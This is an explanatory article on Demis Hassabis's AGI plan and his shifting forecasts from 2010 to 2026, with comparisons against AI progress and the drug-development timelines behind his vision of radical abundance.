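# Demis Hassabis on artificial general intelligence: his forecasts, his vision of radical abundance, and how both compare with events

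## DeepMind's plan to "solve intelligence"

Demis Hassabis is an artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. Google bought it in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, the company builds Gemini, a family of AI models. Throughout, Hassabis has aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He says AGI could bring "radical abundance", a future in which AI has made health, energy and goods plentiful.

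Hassabis came to AI by way of chess, video games and brain science. At nine he captained England's under-11 chess team. He worked in the games industry in the 1990s, studied computer science at Cambridge, and then took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience on memory and imagination. In 2007 he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, lose the ability to picture new scenes as well as the ability to recall old ones. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis presented all of this as preparation for AGI, which he says he had wanted to build since his teens. (Careers do tend to look more planned in hindsight.)

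### The pitch and the twenty-year estimate

Hassabis founded DeepMind with the AI researcher Shane Legg and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, he recalled in a post that DeepMind (2019) published when Suleyman left. The business plan they took to Britain's few venture capitalists had two lines: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Hassabis remembers the investors being "quite confused".

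By solving intelligence, Hassabis meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding what intelligence is in the process. "Everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine, such as the nature of time. He had loved physics at school, but there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help scientists with all of them. The second step has since expanded to include economic productivity and much else. The wording has hardly changed. He gave the Wall Street Journal the same two steps in October 2026, according to a Chinese report on the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

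Hassabis said in an early 2024 podcast interview, Patel's *Demis Hassabis*, that the founders thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project. That puts AGI at around 2030. The figure came from Legg, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, and in 2026 Hassabis still considered it "pretty much on track".

Legg had explained his reasoning in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), just before the company started. He thought the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, though his average was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He started from a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years, which he extended to about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that hardware would then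 probably not hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. For these he looked to neuroscience. The brain appears to use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and Legg took this as a hint that a working AGI could use it too. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years some form of machine learning would be able to do its job.

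Legg extrapolated the hardware half of his forecast from data, but the algorithm half was an informed guess. A commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that if other well-informed people disagreed, 90% confidence required an explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together, and that the ones he had asked gave similar estimates. He admitted that selection bias was quite likely.

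### Why games came first and science second

DeepMind began with games because a game is a small, closed world. A program can play it millions of times at no risk, and the score clearly measures its success. In 2010 researchers had mostly tried reinforcement learning on toy problems, and nobody knew whether it would work on large ones.

The first test was Pong, the 1970s Atari game with two bats and a ball. DeepMind's system received only the screen's roughly 20,000 pixels, with no information about where the ball was or how fast it was moving. For months (Hassabis's recollection varies from two to six) it lost every game 21–0, while the company was running through its couple of million dollars. Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and before long it was winning games. It combined deep learning, which found patterns in the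 pixels, with reinforcement learning, which chose the moves.

DeepMind's main target was Go, a board game with about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for a computer to check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had relied on hand-written rules and a search through millions of moves for each decision. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, learned from experience which moves were plausible and searched only among those, looking at perhaps tens of thousands of positions per move. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with strategies that professionals had not found in centuries of play. Hassabis had been waiting for an AI system to come up with something new before he turned to science. He says DeepMind started AlphaFold, its protein project, as soon as the team got back from the match in Seoul.

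A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Protein structure prediction means working out that shape from the amino acid sequence alone. Finding a single structure by experiment could take years, so a fast and accurate method would speed up research on many diseases and drugs. Hassabis calls structure prediction a root-node problem, one whose solution makes progress possible on many others.

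It also resembled Go. In an interview with a Google colleague, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he listed what he looks for in a problem before applying today's AI to it:

- The possible answers form a space too large to search by brute force. An average protein could fold in about 10^300 ways.
- There is enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can produce more. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, which turned out to be just enough.
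- There is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. In a game it is the score, and in a folding protein it is the free energy, roughly the energy that the molecule can still shed by changing shape.

AlphaFold 2 reached useful accuracy in 2020. DeepMind then predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins and put them in a free public database. Hassabis says more than three million researchers in 190 countries have used it.

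AlphaFold is the best evidence anyone has for the second step of the plan, though DeepMind built it without finishing the first. As Perrigo noted in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025), it can model proteins and not much else. Its success shows that AI can solve a major scientific problem of the kind on Hassabis's list. Plenty of what falls under "everything else" is not of that kind, because nobody can write down the quantity that a good peace treaty or a fair tax system maximises. Even within science, there are few comparable successes. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that there are not enough.

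### From start-up to Google's laboratory

The first step turned out to need enormous computing power, and most of DeepMind's corporate history follows from that. Hassabis sold the company to Google in January 2014 for about $500 million, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said he knew the price was low but thought Google's computers would get him to AGI sooner. He also insisted on a clause barring military use of DeepMind's technology. That clause disappeared in later restructurings, Perrigo reported, and Google has since sold AI systems to militaries. Hassabis denies that he gave way to keep access to Google's computers, and says the world has become more dangerous.

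In 2021 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spun out Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold to design drugs. Hassabis leads that company too. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. The reason was again computing power, since even Google did not have enough for two efforts to build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

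On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his job at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google published the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture" and to influence what happens next. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role.

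Reporters gave a different account of Hassabis's move. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months behind its June target, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Jumper had left in June for Anthropic, a rival laboratory, one day after Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also reported staff anger over an April deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day as Hassabis's move, though Google said the two were unconnected.

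A longer investigation, Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), drew on anonymous accounts from three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. The engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding ability and saw the reshuffle as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

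The delays and departures are not in doubt, but it is an inference that Hassabis lost the job because of them. The most direct statement from Nolan's sources is that the troubles "might" have sped things up. Both accounts could easily be true. Hassabis thinks AGI is a few years off, which is a good reason to want out of daily management, and the company had good reason to let him go because its flagship model was late.

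### The plan as an argument

Hassabis has never set the plan out as a formal argument. What follows is a reconstruction from his interviews.

1. People can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and can do so soon.
2. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress on the world's largest problems.
3. The gains from solving those problems will reach people widely.
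4. Humanity can get through the transition safely.

If all four premises hold, building AGI first and then applying it to everything else is an excellent plan. The plan needs premises 1 and 2 to work, and premises 3 and 4 to be worth doing. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

Hassabis is not equally confident in all of these premises. His own account of drug development limits premise 2. A new drug takes about ten years to develop on average, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail. He wants to do nearly all of the searching and designing on computers, but he accepts that the resulting drugs must still go through human trials, and better design does not make side effects appear sooner. How far intelligence is the bottleneck will vary from problem to problem.

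Premise 3 is closer to a demand than a prediction. At Stanford, Hassabis said that the benefits have to reach everyone, asked how that would happen, and said that the world needs answers now. He can point to the free release of AlphaFold. Perrigo replies that Google has a legal duty to its shareholders and cannot give away expensive tools forever. On premise 4, Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist and trusts human ingenuity under pressure, but he told Perrigo that keeping control of highly capable, self-improving systems is "an extremely difficult challenge".

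### What the brain proves

Hassabis is most confident in the first half of premise 1, that AGI is possible, because general intelligence already exists. The brain is "the only existence proof that we know of", he told Manyika, and although it evolved for hunting and gathering, it has allowed people to invent science and build jets. Hassabis was a student at Cambridge when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and Kasparov impressed him more than the machine because he could hold his own against a supercomputer and also speak five languages, drive a car and do politics.

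The argument starts from the brain, which is a physical object with general intelligence. A physical object can therefore have general intelligence, and no law of nature forbids someone from building another. Extending the argument to computers requires one more assumption, that a computer can do whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. Hassabis makes that assumption openly. He regards the brain as a rough biological version of a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory. Someone who thinks the mind depends on something no algorithm can capture will reject that assumption. AlphaFold gives Hassabis some support, since it showed that an ordinary computer can model a natural process that had looked hopelessly complex, but protein folding is very different from thought.

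If the assumption is right, AGI becomes "a question of when and not if", Hassabis told Patel. He thinks this matters in practice because people push harder once they know something can be done.

The brain's existence doesn't show that AGI is near, though. It was just as good an existence proof in the 1990s, when researchers at MIT and elsewhere were writing rules for intelligent behaviour by hand. By Hassabis's own account, those efforts failed because the rules were wrong or too rigid. The "soon" in premise 1 therefore needs other evidence, such as trends in computing power and what current systems can do.

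The brain does not settle how to build AGI either. DeepMind's founders took some ideas from it, most clearly reinforcement learning. They also bet early, and correctly, on systems that learn rather than follow hand-written rules. But the largest advance of the following years came from the transformer, a design from Google researchers that, unlike any brain, learns language from huge quantities of text alone. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that its success with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years for him, because it meant that a machine could learn so much from the internet without ever acting in the world. He told Manyika that whether larger versions of such models will be enough for AGI is an open empirical question, and that he would not be surprised if it took a few more breakthroughs of the same size.

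## What Hassabis means by AGI and when he expects it

Whether AGI is near depends on what counts as AGI. Hassabis has a demanding definition, which requires a system to have every cognitive ability of the human mind.

One of Hassabis's requirements for AGI is consistency. Today's models have what he calls jagged intelligence, being superb at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast 20VC, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that a model can do amazing things when a question is worded one way and fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly. He said human minds don't have "those kinds of holes".

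For Hassabis, an AGI must also be able to invent new ideas. He told Kantrowitz (2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*) that his benchmark had always been whether a system could come up with its own scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". Programs could already play Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether one could have invented the game. A few months later he told the television programme 60 Minutes that current systems were still "the average of all the human knowledge" (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*).

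This standard is higher than it sounds, because hardly anyone alive could invent Go or discover relativity. Hassabis is in effect comparing the machine with the best humans have ever done, in every field at once.

### What is still missing

Consistency and invention are two of the abilities that Hassabis thinks current models lack. In interviews from 2025 and 2026 he named four more:

- Continual learning, which means learning new things lastingly after training has ended. A company spends months training a model, and once the model is in use it picks up very little. Hassabis suspects that the brain solves this by replaying the day's memories during sleep and working some of them into what it already knows. The problem "has not been cracked yet", he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.
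- Better memory. Models now rely on a long context window, the stretch of text they can take in at once, and users put everything into it. He finds this "a bit brute force".
- Long-term planning. People can plan many years ahead and break a plan into stages, and models are still bad at this.
- A grasp of the physical world. He told Semafor in May 2026 that an AGI will need one, and that it may have to plan in pictures as people do.

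In January 2025 the list also included reasoning, which had dropped off it by April 2026.

Hassabis is unsure how much new science the remaining items will take. On 20VC he put the odds that a missing piece will need a breakthrough at about 50/50, but he also saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Both can be true only if he expects any necessary breakthroughs to come quickly. If "a very good chance" means 80%, for example, AGI would have to arrive within five years in at least 60% of the cases that need a breakthrough, even if it were certain to do so in all the others.

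### The Einstein test and other ways to tell

Hassabis gives the usual benchmarks little weight as evidence of AGI. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he regards high scores on fixed question sets as optimisation for narrow tasks. He has instead proposed the Einstein test, in which a system is given only the physics known before one of Einstein's discoveries to see whether it makes the discovery itself.

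Journalists have reported two versions. In one, which appears in 程's article and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), the system gets human knowledge up to 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². In Kanchwala's version, the system gets knowledge up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 system would start with more help, since it would already have special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed box. But it would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which is a very long way from those ideas.

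Examiners could easily mark either version of the test because they know the right answer, but running it would be harder. Someone would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training text. The remaining text would be tiny compared with what today's models are trained on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training text. A pass would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't show whether the same system could plan a house move.

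According to *Timeline for AGI* (2025), a summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis also suggests two ways to test a system's consistency: run it through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, or let top experts in each field look for its weaknesses.

Some of his colleagues prefer a graded scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. It is "competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults on most mental tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. The paper rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging.

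On this scale AGI arrives gradually, whereas Hassabis sets a single threshold near the top. A "competent" system could do most office work as well as a typical professional and still fail the Einstein test. Much of the upheaval Hassabis expects from AGI could therefore begin years before he would agree that AGI had arrived.

### The forecasts

Hassabis gave few dates for AGI before 2025. He gave none on 60 Minutes in April 2023, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*. (The ten-year outlook in that programme was Pichai's.) Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* that he gave a loose estimate at a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023.

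From 2025 on he gave many more forecasts, including one to WIRED (2025) and one reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The table converts each into a forecast window, which is the range of calendar years it implies, counted from the day he spoke.

| Date | Occasion | What Hassabis said | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding, as recalled to Patel | A twenty-year project | About 2030 |
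| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal event (Bove) | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 |
| February 2024 | Podcast with Patel | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 |
| April 2025 | 60 Minutes (CBS News) | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| June 2025 | Interview with WIRED | 50% chance in five to ten years | Even odds by 2030–2035 |
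| July 2025 | Fridman's podcast (*Timeline for AGI*) | 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit (press reports) | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | 20VC (Versolexis) | "A very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Stanford (McDowell) and Axios | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile (Kanchwala) | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

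Second-hand versions of these statements are often slightly off. The machine-generated Stanford transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", and 澎湃新闻 reported the remark as three to five years. Hassabis clearly meant the year 2030, as he also told Axios that week. On 60 Minutes in 2025, the interviewer mentioned 2030 in a question, according to 9to5Google, though some people remember Hassabis naming the year himself.

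Some of the forecasts look inconsistent only because they measure different things. "50% by 2030" gives equal odds to AGI arriving by 2030 and arriving later. "A very good chance" within five years must mean well over 50%, though he didn't say how much. Someone could coherently give AGI a 20% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 70% by 2031, and would sound more or less hopeful depending on which year an interviewer asked about. Hassabis told 20VC that he has a probability distribution, but he didn't give the figures.

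Other forecasts do conflict. In January 2025 he gave 2030 as his latest date for AGI, but three months later he said 2030 was the earliest it would arrive. In India in February 2026, he reportedly said AGI was five to eight years away, which means 2031 at the earliest. By May he was saying 2030, or possibly 2029. Kanchwala noticed that outlets had given different figures for early 2026 and concluded that the exact trajectory was disputed. No single figure deserves much weight, because people who are asked the same question many times give slightly different answers, and a range such as "five to ten years" is partly a figure of speech.

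### How far the forecast moved in 2026

In October 2026 the press reported that Hassabis had cut his forecast for AGI from "three to five years" to "two to three". Part of the cut is just time passing. If he gave the longer figure in January, the same forecast would have been two and a quarter to four and a quarter years by October. On that assumption, he mainly stopped believing in the later dates, since the far end of his range moved about fifteen months earlier and the near end only about three.

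The change since the spring is clearer. The midpoint of his forecast moved from 2030 in May to roughly spring 2029 in October, about a year earlier. The October midpoint is three and a half years earlier than that of his 60 Minutes forecast, which he gave eighteen months before, in April 2025.

This fits poorly with his claim to have been on track since 2010. When 20VC asked in April 2026 whether his estimate had changed over time, he answered "not really". That October he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The twenty-year plan has still held up well, considering how few people were working on AGI in 2010. But 2030 has been the latest date in one of his forecasts, the earliest in another and the middle of a third, so it is easy to stay on track for 2030 even when the forecast changes. If the October forecast is right, AGI will arrive a year or two earlier than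 DeepMind's founders expected.

He says the timeline is shorter because AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have started to work. He told Axios that he was growing more confident the industry had found the right technical path. Coding agents were also making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement".

### Reasons to doubt the dates

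People have long been wrong about how quickly AI would progress. In 1955 the founders of AI research proposed that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction, which then took the field decades. Hassabis told Patel the joke that AI is always twenty years away. His best reply to it is that DeepMind's estimate had a date, which has come closer as the years have passed. That is a fair answer to the charge that AGI always recedes, but it doesn't show that the last few years of the plan will go as well as the first sixteen.

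It seems odd for Hassabis to list half a dozen missing abilities and then expect AGI in three years, when researchers have worked on several of them for decades. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, one approach to planning in stages, go back to the early 1990s. Hassabis can point out that reasoning came off the list in little more than a year, but nobody knows whether continual learning is the same sort of problem, or whether one good idea could solve it.

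People also use the term AGI loosely. 程 remarks drily that AGI had already arrived at a rival company next door the month before. Blizine (2026) carried an article calling AGI a "somewhat vaporous talking point" that companies had used to justify 60-hour weeks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Hassabis reached the same number 21 months later, but Amodei's "almost all" would allow for a system that never invents anything. Hassabis is less open than most to the criticism that the term is vague, because he has kept a definition that is hard to meet.

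Hassabis also has an interest in how soon people expect AGI. At Stanford he suggested that some of his peers might have "ulterior motives" for their pronouncements, such as raising money, but Google sells AI too. Still, his 2025 forecasts were mostly longer than Amodei's, and he told Kantrowitz that year that no laboratory would reach AGI in 2025. His admitted wish to create urgency seems more worrying, because it gives him a reason to lean towards the early end of what he believes. In January 2026 he called talk of the singularity, by which he means the era around the arrival of AGI, "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Four months later he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills" of the singularity. He told Axios that he had picked "a little bit provocative" words to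 make governments and economists prepare, and he may well be right that they should.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The evidence for fast progress is strongest on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the doubling continued for two more years, to the start of Hassabis's window, the time horizon would reach about 2,700 hours, well over a working year.

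Such a model would have made a lot of progress on long-term planning, at least in software. But the extrapolation is fragile, and a 50% success rate is far from the consistency Hassabis wants. Time horizons also don't measure continual learning, since a model can finish a long job and retain nothing from it for the next one.

Current models do less well on consistency. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That gap supports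 Hassabis's low opinion of benchmarks. The models also reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to invention, and the year's most famous results came from models at Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind's main rivals:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).
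- By July Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), thought that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.
- In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).
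- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

These results deserve serious attention from anyone who thought in 2025 that language models could only recombine what they had read. But each one settles a question that a person had already asked. Hassabis distinguished between proving existing conjectures and inventing new ones in January 2025, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his standard afterwards.

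The line is less clear than he suggests, because a hard proof can require new concepts, and a counterexample is a new object that someone has to think up. But a mathematician with a conjecture knows what to aim for and can check whether a proof works. Einstein in 1911 had no statement to prove, and had to decide that gravity needed a new theory, choose which principles to keep, and find equations that nobody had written down. Claude also had human help with the direction. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). An AI system that posed its own conjecture, one good enough that mathematicians dropped other work to pursue it, would be much closer to what Hassabis is asking for.

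## Radical abundance in medicine, science and the economy

Hassabis uses "radical abundance" to mean an end to scarcity, which he expects to come from AI that solves scientific problems. The engineer Eric Drexler had already used the phrase as the title of a 2013 book about nanotechnology. Drexler expected abundance to come from factories that assemble products with atomic precision.

In Hassabis's vision, radical abundance comes from solving root-node problems, whose solutions make other advances possible. He told WIRED in June 2025 that these include terrible diseases, short lifespans and the need for new energy sources, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. Cheap fusion power, for example, would also help dry countries turn seawater into drinking water. But energy makes up only around a third to a half of the cost of desalinated water,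 so even with free power these countries would still have to pay for the plants and pipes.

He has attached several dates to this picture:

- In April 2025 he told 60 Minutes that the end of disease could be within reach in a decade, CBS News reported. That means about 2035.
- In June 2025 he told WIRED that people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and that this would begin in 2030.
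- In February 2026 he told Fortune that "done right", a new golden era of discovery would arrive in 10 to 15 years, or 2036 to 2041. It would include personalised medicine, new materials and perhaps fusion, better solar power or better batteries.
- Asked by Manyika what they would be discussing in 2050, he hoped it would be how to navigate a world of radical abundance.

The dates are compatible if the golden era starts small in 2030 and takes a decade or two to build up. The space claim is by far the weakest. At its speed of about 17 kilometres a second, Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. An AGI might design a far faster ship, but somebody would have to build it, and even light takes over four years to get there. By February 2026 Hassabis was calling the stars humanity's "destiny" without giving a date.

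At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis said AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade, according to 澎湃新闻. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times the pace. Income per head in Britain roughly doubled between 1760 and 1860. Doubling it in a decade would require growth of about 7% a year, which rich countries have almost never managed.

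### How long a drug takes

All of this assumes that a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Medicine is a good test of that assumption, because Hassabis considers health the most important use of AI and because drug companies have measured how long each stage of their work takes.

Drug development starts from a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for each stage in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The figures are old, but the stages are still the same.

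| Stage | What happens | Years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | Chemists find a compound that acts on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Hit to lead | They turn it into a workable starting point | 1.5 | 75% |
| Lead optimisation | They improve its strength, safety and absorption | 2 | 85% |
| Preclinical | They test it in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | Doctors check safety and dose in a small group | 1.5 | 54% |
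| Phase 2 | They look for signs that it works in patients | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | They compare it with the alternatives in a large group | 2.5 | 70% |
| Review | A regulator decides whether to approve it | 1.5 | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years, and about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. Other figures differ somewhat; Hassabis gives ten years and 10%. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which credits its figures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives pass rates of about 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases, or 6–7% overall. In both sets of figures, only about a third of drugs get through Phase 2.

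Suppose AI cuts the first three stages, the design work, from four and a half years to four weeks, and everything else takes as long as before. The total would fall by a third, from 13.5 years to about 9.1, but even instant design would leave nine years of testing and review. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, similarly suggested that AI could eventually take five years off discovery but could not bypass human safety trials (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*).

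On 60 Minutes, Hassabis said that it takes ten years on average to "design" a drug and that AI might cut this to months or weeks. But the ten years include the trials, and only the design could shrink to weeks. This matters for his claim about the end of disease, because at the average pace a drug reaches patients nine years after it enters preclinical testing. To meet a 2035 deadline, chemists would have had to finish designing the cures by about the spring of 2026.

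Clinical trials can go faster. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the trial phases, and the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Those conditions rarely apply to other diseases. Alzheimer's disease, for example, progresses slowly, so researchers testing whether a drug slows it have to wait for the patients who didn't get the drug to decline.

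### Better candidates and simulated cells

Hassabis's main reply is that AI will also produce better drug candidates, so fewer will fail. This could matter more than speed. If the Phase 2 pass rate doubled from 34% to 68% and the other phases' rates stayed the same, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of Phase 1 trials.

Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. Of those tested in Phase 2, about 40% had passed, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. This is roughly what we would expect if AI has become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not at predicting whether acting on a particular target will help patients.

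For that second problem Hassabis wants a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for scientists to run most of their experiments on a computer and use the laboratory to check the results. He told Manyika he has dreamed of this for over twenty years. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how pairs of biological molecules interact. The next steps might be to simulate a pathway (a chain of such interactions), then a whole yeast cell, and eventually a more complex organism. He also expects regulators to come to trust such predictions as AI-designed drugs build up a record. The FDA announced in April 2025 that it would phase out animal testing for some drugs in favour of methods that include computer models. But animal tests belong to the preclinical year. The much longer human trials would get shorter only if regulators trusted a simulation to stand in for patients, and they can't know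 whether it is accurate enough until many drugs have gone through full trials.

Jeffrey Reid, who co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, a drug company's large gene-sequencing operation, thinks the ambition to solve all disease is badly framed. In *Only a Constellation of Stars* (2026), Reid argues that predicting a protein's structure is a problem of chemistry and geometry, and that success at it does not carry over to the physiology, immunology, pharmacology and trial design that solving all disease also requires. Reid counts 55 years of promises to cure everything, none of them kept, though most led to real if mundane progress. The Regeneron centre promised only to define drug targets and improve drug development, and by Reid's account it has since produced more than forty new targets and drug programmes.

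Reid's argument counts against the slogan and the ten-year date, but less against Hassabis's research plan, because the virtual cell is an attempt to model the physiology that Reid says AlphaFold leaves out. No one knows whether a virtual cell can be built. AlphaFold learned from a collection of protein structures, and no comparable collection exists for everything that happens inside a living cell.

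### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Hassabis is testing these ideas himself at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he still runs. In August 2026 he wrote to staff, "It's time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world," in a message quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*. He thought the best way to do this would be to help cure diseases such as cancer.

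Isomorphic Labs has been slow to reach patients. In January 2025 Hassabis said that it would "hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of that year (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). In May 2026 he said that he "misspoke" the first time and had meant preclinical trials (Quartz, 2026). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 remarks of Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, who called human trials the next big milestone and said "we're getting very close" (Nolan, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, 2025).

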